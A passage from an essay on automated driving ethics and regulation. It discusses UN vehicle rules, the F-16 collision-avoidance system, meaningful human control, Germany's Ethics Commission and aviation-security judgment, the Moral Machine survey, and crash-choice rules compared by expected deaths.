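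The driver's override also has a limit. According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, and a firm turn of the wheel or press of the brake normally does so. But a later clause lets the system reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. If a driver wakes startled and pulls the wheel towards a lorry, the car may resist. This goes further than the argument from the default, which assumes that no human has decided, because here the machine may stop something a human has done. The best defence is probably that a startled pull on the wheel is a reflex and not a deliberate decision, but the machine can't tell which it is.

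### The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles

Regulation 157 relies on a driver who can eventually take over. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved two parallel sets of rules for automated driving in general, including vehicles with no driver's controls. Regulation 185, which began as document WP.29/2026/137, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

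Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules would take effect in about a month. However, the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls Regulation 185 a draft and gives the treaty's parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

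Unlike Regulation 157, the draft of the new global regulation sets no numerical performance limits. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Under the draft, quoted in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". According to UN News, the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

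So there is no equivalent of the 5 m/s² limit, and the quoted clauses don't make action in a critical situation depend on a human. This approach can cover city streets, where a single braking threshold would suit few situations. But outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a particular car should have acted, because the answer depends on the manufacturer's safety case and how the authority judged it.

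For cases in which the system can't continue, the rules distinguish automated features that need a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, from those that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle whose fallback user is missing or doesn't respond must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's newer name for a minimal risk condition. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the expected result as a full stop with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. The rules specify when the vehicle must reach this condition, but not how.

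Automated driving features must meet the same standard with or without a fallback user. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed correcting draft guidance on this point. SAE wrote that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for.

The drafters are still working on the case in which a human is present but has too little time to take over. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed several amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. One would require the system to go to a mitigated risk condition if there isn't enough time for a handover, rather than start the handover anyway. This would be an emergency exception in the strict sense, because the lack of time itself would remove the human's chance to take over.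 Another would let the system take back full control from a person who has begun to take over but isn't controlling the vehicle safely.

### The F-16's last-moment recovery

Military aviation has a system that acts only when the pilot has run out of time. Fast-jet pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which it had developed with NASA and the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

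The system constantly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. As long as the recovery would clear the ground by a margin, the system does nothing. When the margin is about to disappear, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

The developers gave the collision avoidance system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions with the ground. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them away from the ground would spoil their missions and tempt them to switch it off. To keep false alarms rare, the developers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes. A pilot can also stop a recovery with a switch on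 the control stick.

On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The instructor, who was flying nearby, saw the danger and radioed the student to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up as the student was coming round. The instructor had made the right decision in time but had no way to carry it out. By Lockheed Martin's count, the system has saved at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

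The decision rule explains why waiting until the last moment works so well here. An alert pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so, so each moment without a response makes it more likely that the threat is real. Waiting does almost no harm until the margin disappears, because the recovery will still succeed. By the time the system acts, p is high, the chance of a timely human response is close to zero, and acting can still prevent nearly all of the loss.

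A car rarely has such good conditions. The ground stays where the map shows it, but a child may stop, turn back or start to run. The F-16 can usually pull up without endangering anyone else, while a car that brakes or swerves may hit other people. If the car brakes only once the danger is confirmed, it will often hit the child at a higher speed. Designers of automatic brakes therefore have to accept more false alarms than the designers of the F-16's system did, or let the car slow gently before the danger is confirmed.

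## The case that humans have already decided in advance

The F-16's recovery system acts without the pilot's approval, but people chose its priorities and the margin at which it intervenes. On one view, those choices were the human decision, and the machine only carries it out. The rule then needs no emergency exception, because engineers, regulators and users decided earlier, with more thought than any pilot or driver can manage in the last two seconds.

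A choice of this kind is an advance decision. Supporters of an exception would also let a car brake for a child, but they have to show that the machine does less harm by acting than by doing nothing. Someone who relies on an advance decision has to show that a person actually decided what the machine would do, and a good safety record doesn't prove that.

The view can easily count too many things as human decisions. People also chose the criteria by which a bank's software rejects a loan application. If that made every rejection a human decision, Article 22 of the GDPR would hardly ever apply. Defenders of the view therefore have to say which earlier choices count and why those choices can replace a decision made at the time.

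### When a machine's action belongs to a person

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from a theory of personal responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them from stepping into the street to help a stranger fails the first requirement, and someone who acts because they were brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that include machines, and from this they derive two conditions for human control, tracking and tracing.

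The test for tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks children in the road if, in a wide range of circumstances, it would register a child whenever one was there and would not register one otherwise. It must also act on the human reasons that make the child's presence matter. Those reasons may be a designer's or a legislator's, even if the person in the car has others. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classic control engineering, in which control means a causal link between an operator and a machine.

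Tracing takes its name from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to choose responsibly at the moment of the crash but chose to drink beforehand. With a machine, at least one person involved must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for what it does. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result.

Airliners carry collision avoidance systems, and according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the default policy in a split-second emergency is to defer to the system, although the pilot can override it. A pilot who could have checked beforehand whether the system would allow a proper response, and didn't, may be responsible for the result. If the pilot had good reason to rely on engineers and inspectors who failed to do their part, they may be responsible instead.

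### The emergency brake

An emergency brake satisfies the tracking condition if it stops for a child and ignores a plastic bag, at noon and at dusk, whether the child is running or in a wheelchair. No sensor does this perfectly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a reasonable threshold of reliability. Designers also have to choose how sure the system must be before it brakes, and therefore how many needless stops to accept for each real danger, a trade-off no driver could work out on the road.

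The relevant reasons can also conflict. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses an example by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. Lucy takes manual control of her automated car because she feels like driving. She then fails to slow down for an obstruction, and the car takes back control. Under their proposed rule, the car follows an immediate wish such as Lucy's only if it doesn't conflict with a more general reason such as safety. The same argument could be used to defend an automatic brake that overrides the driver.

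The tracing condition is harder to satisfy than it seems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. As a result, nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. The same could happen with an automatic brake that works poorly at night, if its engineers consider night driving the owner's responsibility and the owner believes the car detects everything.

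Kozlovski adds that the framework deliberately leaves open whether the responsible person must understand the system's inner workings or only how it usually behaves. For a brake with a few fixed rules, one engineer can understand both.

### Decisions made before launch

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, argue that humans must make every moral decision but that a machine may carry one out later. On their account, a guided torpedo decides nothing when it hits its target, because people made the moral decision before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature is a harder case. So is an unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. They see no sharp line between carrying out a decision and making one, and say that it depends on how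 freely the machine can interpret its orders.

An emergency brake is more like the mine than the torpedo, because people chose a class of cases and a response without picking out the particular child it will stop for. But if a shadow triggers the brake, the usual result is a needless stop, whereas a mine triggered by the wrong ship may sink it. An advance decision should therefore be more precise when a mistake in applying it would do more harm.

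People who decide beforehand have time to think but know less about the circumstances than people who decide on the spot, who may have no time to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend settling as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. Nobody can use extra information about the circumstances in the last two seconds before a crash, but a loan officer has time to read the actual application, so the bank can't rely on its earlier choice of criteria.

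*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) calls these two kinds of control "control-by-design" and a "finger on the button", and finds both in the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. At international talks, the US delegation argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each strike exercises little judgement, and that people can also exercise judgement through automation. This argument supports deciding in advance for emergencies that leave time only for a reflex.

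Control by design can amount to very little, though. Officials could waive both the testing and the override requirements of the 2012 directive for an urgent military need, which left a legal review as the only binding check. Firlej and Taeihagh found that US federal guidance on cars dealt with reliability but not with how a car should behave when a crash is unavoidable, which can be left undecided even in a reliable car.

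*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander record the decision in an "advance control directive", signed before sending out an autonomous system that people won't be able to supervise because it acts too fast, too slowly or out of contact. The directive would describe what the system can do, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and what the manufacturer and the commander are each responsible for. It would also specify what the system must record for later review.

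The commander would prepare the directive by working through simulations with lawyers and technical experts, slowing fast events so that people could reason about each step. The team could update the directive after each operation. One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a set of rules for robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. On lethal uses, Devitt argues only that any use people consider justified should have such a directive.

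The model for this argument is the advance care directive, in which patients say which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. Devitt concedes that, although directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, much evidence suggests that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover what actually happens. Devitt answers that designers can restrict a machine to the functions people are able to plan for. This answer is good for an emergency brake, which does one thing, but weaker for a car that does all the driving.

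Devitt also takes from medicine the idea that consent requires adequate information. A commander who signs after hearing only some of the facts hasn't really decided. By the same standard, a car buyer who accepts the terms on a screen has decided very little about how the brake responds to pedestrians.

### A choice that someone else made

Unlike a patient who signs a directive about their own care, an engineer decides about other people's lives. The German Ethics Commission discusses this problem in section 1.3 of its report, using the example of a highly automated car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. A driver in control could go over the cliff and die, or continue and risk killing the children. In the automated car, the programmer or a self-learning machine would have to make that choice.

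The Commission accepts that the programmer might choose correctly, in line with what society broadly agrees is right. It still objects that this is an external decision, made in general terms by someone without a driver's intuitive grasp of the scene. If this practice were taken to its conclusion, people would no longer govern themselves in matters of their own life and death but would be subject to a law from outside them, which Kant called heteronomy. The Commission also fears a paternalistic state that prescribes the correct ethical action through software.

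This objection is more persuasive for the driver than for the children. The driver loses the chance to choose whether to die for them, but the children's lives depended on somebody else's choice anyway. So did the life of the girl in Santa Monica, and a taxi passenger has never had the driver's choice either. The objection also depends on the driver having time to choose, which is doubtful if the children are two seconds away. It doesn't apply if the car can stop in time, because then nobody has to be sacrificed.

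Defenders of advance decisions can reply that road users are already subject to general rules that other people wrote before the emergency. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat US traffic codes and court rulings together as a social contract that covers most emergencies. A Texas court, for example, held that drivers commit no offence if they prudently leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist.

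A driver may plead necessity for breaking a traffic rule if harm was imminent, there was no reasonable lawful way to avoid it, and breaking the rule did less harm than obeying it would have. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". D'Amato and colleagues turn this law into three instructions for an automated car, in order of priority: keep its duty of care to every road user, avoid harm, and obey the traffic code. The car could therefore break the speed limit to escape a collision if this didn't breach its duty to anyone else.

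The Ethics Commission accepts part of this reply in section 1.6 of its report. It says general programming to reduce injuries could be justified if it lowers every road user's risk equally. Before the emergency, nobody knows who the victim will be, so everyone has a reason to want the programming. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects the population but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. It doesn't extend the argument to sacrificing one person to save others. The condition is hard to meet even for automatic braking, because a system that detects adults better than children doesn't lower everyone's risk equally.

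The comparison with law is weak in one respect, because legislators write general rules but a judge later applies them to the particular case. According to the Commission's rule 8, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully under German law but isn't necessarily culpable, and programmers can't easily turn such hindsight judgements into instructions. Programmers have to turn a "reasonable and prudent" following distance into a number before anyone knows the circumstances. The reply therefore works for braking when someone is in the road, where the general rule is nearly always right, but less well where the law depends on a judge to excuse an unusual act.

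Legislators also answer to voters, unlike a company's engineers. The Commission's rule 12 would narrow this difference by making guidance on how to program these vehicles public and having an independent body review it.

Kozlovski raises a problem that better rules may not solve. Sometimes the reasons favour neither option, even though the options aren't equally good, as when someone chooses between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. A machine that responded perfectly to every relevant reason would still need some way to choose. On one view Kozlovski discusses, people settle such choices by committing themselves to an option and making it their own. If that is right, a programmer who chooses for them takes away what section 1.3 is meant to protect.

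### What people decide about a learned system

An advance decision is easiest to identify when somebody wrote the response down, but for many newer driving systems nobody did. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes end-to-end driving systems as turning raw sensor data directly into driving commands, without separate modules for each part of the task. These systems learn by imitating examples of driving or by trial and error with rewards. *Argus* (2025) notes that they don't need extensive hand-written rules. If a sofa falls off a lorry at night beside a cyclist, the car will respond, but no engineer wrote that response and perhaps nobody imagined the scene.

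People still chose the training data and the goal, ran the tests and approved the release. Van Diggelen and colleagues count the choice of training examples as a form of control beforehand. This control is loose because whoever picks the examples doesn't know what the system will learn from them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background.

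Suppose a self-driving car had learned to predict pedestrians from painted crossings. It would pass every test at a crossing but might not brake for a girl coming out between two parked cars. Such a car would not be carrying out its designers' decision that it should stop for people.

Engineers can't easily check for this by looking inside the system. According to *CARE Drive* (2026), existing ways of building human reasons into automated driving rely on intermediate steps that are available in modular systems but not in end-to-end models. Testers can still study tracking from outside, because it depends on what the car would do if the facts were different. For example, they can remove the painted crossing, keep the pedestrian and see whether the car still brakes. However, they can only vary the facts they think of. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public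 evidence for these systems still consists mostly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees. Software that keeps learning after its release is even harder to test, and Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that nobody can test it exhaustively.

A regulator that approves a driverless car after testing it accepts a certain risk, but doesn't decide what the car will do in a particular emergency. Similarly, a driving examiner who passes a learner decides that the learner is fit to drive, but doesn't decide what the learner will do when a child runs into the road two years later. The learner makes that decision, whereas a driverless car has no human driver to make it. The regulator's approval would therefore satisfy UNESCO's paragraph 26 only if "final human determination" means deciding whether to use the system at all.

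Humans can decide more in advance by setting a more specific standard. Regulation 157 defines when a collision risk is imminent and how the car must respond. If a learned system reliably meets that requirement, governments have decided the response even though no engineer programmed it.

A safety case can be equally specific. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, applies one method to an end-to-end vehicle. Developers break safety down into traceable claims and attach evidence and explicit counterarguments, called defeaters. One claim might be that the car can stop from 30 km/h for a child who steps out 25 metres ahead. An official who approves that claim after weighing the evidence and defeaters has made a decision about such children, which approving a claim about average crashes per million miles would not do.

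Engineers can also put a prewritten response back into a car with a learned planner. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* predicts that practical systems will need ways to constrain or monitor the learned planner during driving. *Argus* is a monitor of this kind, which takes over when it detects a hazard and then lets the system recover. Its response is based on the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. In tests with three end-to-end systems, it prevented about 64% of safety violations. The car can carry out the response people chose only if the monitor recognises the hazard.

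### When an advance decision counts

An advance decision can substitute for a human decision made in the moment if it meets four conditions. The first is that the people who made it foresaw the class of cases, though not each case. "A person in the car's path" is a suitable class because nearly every case in it calls for the same response. "Any dangerous situation" is too broad because the machine would have to work out for itself what the decision required.

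To have decided in advance, people must also have known how the machine would respond. They can read the instructions if it follows a fixed rule, but they need to test a learned system in settings varied enough to rule out reliance on misleading cues, such as recognizing wolves by the snow behind them.

An identifiable person must have made the decision, with the authority to make it and an understanding of what the machine can do. Large projects can easily fail to meet this requirement. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that control over an automated car may be spread among government, regulators, the manufacturer and the driver, and each could assume that another had made the decision. Having someone sign a specific safety claim would help, regardless of who is legally liable for a crash.

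Finally, people need a way to revise the decision, because some of what they foresaw will turn out to be wrong. Without revision, a mistake would recur in every car with the same software, although revision comes too late for the first victim. Under the Ethics Commission's rule 11, manufacturers must keep observing the systems they have delivered and improve them where this is possible and reasonable. Under rule 8, a public agency would ideally collect the lessons of accidents.

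An ordinary emergency brake can meet all four conditions, in which case the rule needs no exception. A learned system that swerves around the falling sofa in a way nobody foresaw fails at least the first two. The swerve may still have been the car's best option, but its defenders would have to justify it as an exception by pointing to the harm it prevented.

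## The case for keeping some choices closed to machines

A car that swerves around a fallen sofa into an empty lane harms nobody, even if no engineer foresaw the swerve. If a cyclist is riding in that lane, the same swerve moves the danger from the people in the car to someone who was safe. Some people would allow the first swerve but forbid the second. They think a machine may act without a human decision when it can avoid harm, but not when it would have to decide who suffers it.

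Some people object to selecting a victim by program at all, rather than to the machine deciding too fast or without asking. Neither a shortage of time nor a decision made in advance changes their view. Even if a government debated for years before telling cars to hit the smaller group, and met every condition for deciding in advance, these people would still call the instruction wrong.

### Rules 8 and 9 of the German Ethics Commission

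The German Ethics Commission set out a version of this view in rules 8 and 9 of its report and defended it in section 1.6. According to rule 8, no one can program a choice between lives in a way that is beyond ethical question, because the choice depends on the situation, including how the people in it happen to behave. The Commission added that no system can replace or anticipate the judgement of a responsible driver.

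This gives the driver too much credit, since a driver has perhaps a second and a half and mostly acts from habit. The Commission also accepted a rough general rule in Rule 7, which puts people before property. It admits in section 1.4 that this could go wrong if the damaged property is a road tanker that spills its oil, or equipment that keeps the power on in a large city. The Commission adopted the rule anyway because it is feasible and should reduce accidents in most cases. So imprecision alone can't be the reason for refusing a rule about lives.

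The rest of the reason is in rule 9, which applies when an accident is unavoidable:

- Nobody may distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

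The Commission uses its comparison to vaccination to reconcile the ban on offsetting with the permission to reduce injuries. The comparison supports programming that lowers everyone's risk equally, but not steering into a particular person to save several others. Under the stricter summary in a paper of the German parliament, the Bundestag, general programming may reduce injuries only within the limits set by the other three points. On that reading, engineers may program a car to brake in whatever way injures the fewest people, but not to steer into one person to miss two.

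The Commission was divided over whether an autonomous vehicle should save the greater number. In section 1.6, it first calls any killing by such a vehicle wrong without exception. It then considers cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many as possible. In those cases, it seemed reasonable to require the action that would result in the fewest deaths, but the members could not agree in every respect and asked for further study.

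Much depends on who counts as already in danger. If a car is skidding towards three people and can still miss either one or two of them, all three are in danger. If two people are in the car's path and a third is standing in the next lane, the third is in danger only once the car steers that way. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, reads the passage broadly, as possibly permitting a car to turn away from a larger group and hit a smaller one. If that reading is right, the exception allows almost everything the ban on offsetting would otherwise prohibit.

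### The hijacked aircraft

The Commission based its ban partly on a German court case about shooting down aircraft. In January 2005, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use to kill people. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the provision. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the provision violated the right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity, insofar as it affected innocent people on board.

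The court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), sets out the reasoning. The passengers are already helpless in the hands of the hijackers. A state that kills them to save people on the ground also treats them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation, and denies them the value that each human being has for their own sake. The court rejected several ways around this:

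- The passengers are going to die anyway. The court answered that human life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live.
- People who board an aircraft presumably consent to its being shot down in such a case. The court called this an unrealistic fiction.
- The passengers have become part of the weapon. For the court, anyone who argues this has almost openly stopped seeing them as human beings.
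- The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground. It does, but it may use only constitutional means.

The result was different for an aircraft that was empty or carried only the attackers. Attackers are responsible for what they started and can end the danger at any time by giving up. The provision was void in these cases too, but only because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

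The constitution required the whole federal government to decide whether to send the armed forces into an emergency that affected more than one German state. The Act let the defence minister decide with the interior minister when the government could not meet in time. The court also objected that there would hardly ever be enough time, so the two ministers would decide in the government's place regularly and not just in exceptional cases. An emergency exception to a rule about who decides can replace the rule in this way if every case the rule covers is an emergency.

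The judgment's implications for cars are less clear. The state doesn't need the passengers to die to stop the aircraft, so many philosophers would call their deaths a foreseen side effect, not a means. The court nevertheless described the killing as a means. A principle that broad would seem to cover the pedestrian in the next lane too, whose death isn't needed to save anyone either.

Kirchmair thinks the comparison between shooting down an airliner and swerving a car is misleading. Shooting down an airliner means almost certain death for particular people whom the state has targeted, while swerving only changes several people's chances of being hit and of surviving. Road users also share the dangers of the road, and may be in the larger group one day and the smaller group the next, which isn't true of airline passengers and a crowd in a stadium. This is a good reason not to apply the airliner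 judgment mechanically to cars. But it becomes weaker as the car's predictions improve, because a car that could foresee a death with near certainty would be in much the same position as the air force.

### What the Road Traffic Act adopted

In 2021, parliament turned part of the Commission's report into law by adding section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which dates from 1909. In the current official text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), paragraph 2 requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that:

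- is designed to avoid and reduce damage
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests when damage to one or another is unavoidable, with human life given the highest priority
- doesn't weigh people further by personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering one life or another

The last point refers to endangering lives (*Gefährdung*), so it applies to the distribution of risk even if nobody is hurt in the end.

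Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims, but it didn't require cars to save the greater number either. In 2016 a Mercedes representative suggested that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. According to Kirchmair, the transport ministry responded in its 2022 decree on approving and operating these vehicles by requiring that the protection of other people not rank below that of the occupants (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*). The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles contain the same requirement and the same ban on weighing personal characteristics.

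The Act does reserve some decisions for a human. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get around a parked van, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person and decides whether to approve it. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that the supervisor orders if it would endanger someone. In an imminent crash, the accident-avoidance system acts without human approval, even when the car can't stop and the system's response determines who is hit.

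### Staying in lane is also a choice

Suppose a driverless car can't stop, with two people in its path and one in the next lane. If its engineers have programmed it never to steer towards anyone, they have already decided that the two will die. The ban on choosing a victim therefore amounts to a rule that the victim is whoever is in front.

Kirchmair turns this into a legal argument, based on the same article of the European Convention on Human Rights as the duty to admit self-driving cars. The state has to justify whatever it decides. If it forbids cars from saving the larger of two groups, it lets that group die although the car could have saved them. If it requires cars to save the larger group, it is responsible for the deaths in the smaller one. If it leaves the matter open, as Germany did, carmakers decide. In Kirchmair's view, the Convention neither requires nor forbids saving the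 greater number, but a legislature has to choose. The German Act is therefore a poor model for other countries, because it avoids the hardest question.

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem. In 1967 Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway trolley who can steer only towards five workers or towards one. She argued that the driver will kill somebody either way, and so may choose the smaller number. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who would let the five die by doing nothing, and found that turning the trolley still seemed permissible. But it seemed wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, even though the numbers were the same. Explaining this difference became known as the trolley problem.

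A self-driving car resembles Foot's driver more than the bystander, since it will hit someone whichever way it goes, and this supports the objection. But Kirchmair warns against using these cases to program cars. Foot and Thomson assumed they knew the right answer in each case and were looking for the principle behind it. German criminal lawyers invented similar cases to work out whether to punish a person afterwards, which is a different question from how to program every car beforehand.

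Defenders of the ban can reply that a fixed response doesn't compare people. The car would have braked the same way for anyone, so nobody has judged the two people in front to be worth less than the one beside them. This preserves an important part of the argument from dignity, but it doesn't make the two deaths an act of fate. Whoever set the default knew that it would sometimes kill two people instead of one, so the default needs a separate justification.

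### What the public was asked

The largest attempt to find out what people want automated cars to do was *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues. Visitors to a website saw a car that couldn't stop and chose which of two groups it should hit. The groups differed in size and in who was in them, such as children or old people, doctors or homeless people, and pedestrians obeying or breaking the law. The site ran in ten languages and collected about 40 million answers from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

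Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people of higher social status and those crossing lawfully. Answers varied between three broad groups of countries, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. Too few people from African countries took part for an African group to emerge.

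Later critics' main objection was that the website made people choose. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran a much smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 participants, that added the option of treating both sides equally. The share who wanted to spare people of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to treat young and old alike. Many of the original answers may therefore show only which side people pick when they have to choose. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, has explained that the team included social status to show the limits of using such surveys to make policy.

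Scholars dispute whether the preference for the larger group survives this criticism. Paulo and Kirchmair's *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025) calls it perhaps their most important finding, reporting that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer's reply to the book, *Enter Technico* (2025), argues from the study's supplementary data that these two figures are swapped. If so, more people wanted equal treatment for large and small groups than for young and old, which would be surprising but not impossible. Because the key figure is in doubt, the study is weak support for either side.

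Paulo and Kirchmair don't think a survey should settle the matter. They adapt a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, in which a policy has more support the better it fits both considered public preferences and established moral theories. Where these give no clear answer, Paulo and Kirchmair decide on the basis of human rights. On age, for example, survey results are mixed, and a utilitarian might favour the young because they have more years to live, while a Kantian would forbid the distinction. The right to equal treatment therefore rules out considering age.

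The resulting list of rules makes reducing risk the main principle. It also requires cars to save the greatest number, respect traffic rules, and limit active interference and deliberate killing as far as possible. If two people are ahead of the car and one is beside it, saving the greatest number requires swerving, but limiting interference counts against it. This conflict illustrates Hölzer's complaint that the method doesn't explain how to balance such considerations.

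### A coin toss or the brakes

A car could use a random number to avoid selecting a victim itself. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977, in *Should the Numbers Count?*, that tossing a coin gives each person an equal chance of survival, whatever the size of the groups. Choosing at random avoids ranking people, and it addresses the objection that a fixed rule always sacrifices whoever is in front.

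But the coin gives the person in the next lane, who was safe, a one-in-two chance of being hit. It also kills more people than always saving the larger group. Suppose that every hit is fatal, and that a group of two is in front of the car as often as beside it, with one person in the other lane. Always saving the larger group then kills one person per crash, while tossing a coin kills an average of 1.5. Always staying in lane also kills an average of 1.5, since it kills one person half the time and two the other half. So the coin saves no more lives than this simpler rule, and it makes the car harder for other people to predict. According to Kirchmair, participants in early versions of the Moral Machine showed little interest in a random option.

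Hölzer defends the fixed response, arguing that in a crash a car should brake by default and not swerve, because braking adds less uncertainty than steering. Hölzer works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, although the article is part of a doctoral project and the views are Hölzer's own. The article points out that cars can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, sometimes miscount the people in front of them, and may miss someone entirely. Other road users may jump aside or brake, and a car that leaves the road may roll over or hit an obstacle.

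Existing rules already restrict some of these choices. UN Regulation 157 forbids a swerve that causes another collision. As Hölzer describes it, the regulation also requires that swerving be at least as safe for everyone as braking and not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably. Hölzer also notes that Thomson eventually gave up the view that the bystander may turn the trolley. If even that intuition is insecure, it is a poor basis for programming millions of cars.

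Another of Hölzer's arguments is less convincing. Most real dilemmas would probably begin with somebody breaking a traffic rule, and Hölzer finds it questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against the lives of those who caused the danger. In Bigman and Gray's study, 53.1% preferred to spare people who were following the rules, even when they could choose to treat both groups equally. But a child who runs into the road has usually broken a rule, and few people would think she had a weaker claim to be saved. A stronger argument is that the person in the next lane has done nothing to justify being put at risk, whether or not the person in front is at fault.

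Hölzer's case for braking is strong today, but it supports closing the choice to machines only until engineers can manage the uncertainty. This implies that better sensors and predictions could justify a swerve. Someone who relies on dignity would forbid the swerve even then. The two agree about nearly every car now on the road and would disagree only about a car that could predict the outcome well.

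### One person ahead and two in the next lane

The rules differ when a car can't stop before it reaches a pedestrian and two more pedestrians are in the next lane. If every hit is fatal, staying in lane kills one person and swerving kills two.

Now suppose the outcome is uncertain. If the car brakes in its lane, it hits the person ahead at reduced speed, with a 30% chance of killing them. If it swerves, each of the two people in the next lane has a 25% chance of being hit. Because a car can't brake as hard while turning, anyone it hits has a 50% chance of dying. Each of the two therefore has a 12.5% chance of dying (0.25 × 0.5), so the expected number of deaths is 0.25 if the car swerves, compared with 0.30 if it stays in its lane.

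The table shows both versions, and a third in which the groups have changed places.

| Rule | One ahead, two beside, every hit fatal | One ahead, two beside, outcome uncertain | Two ahead, one beside, every hit fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane, or rule 9 read strictly | stays: 1 death | stays: 0.30 | stays: 2 deaths |
| Fewest expected deaths | stays: 1 death | swerves: 0.25 | swerves: 1 death |
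| Coin toss | 1.5 on average | 0.275 on average | 1.5 on average |
| Lowest risk for the person worst off | no preference | swerves: 0.25 | no preference |

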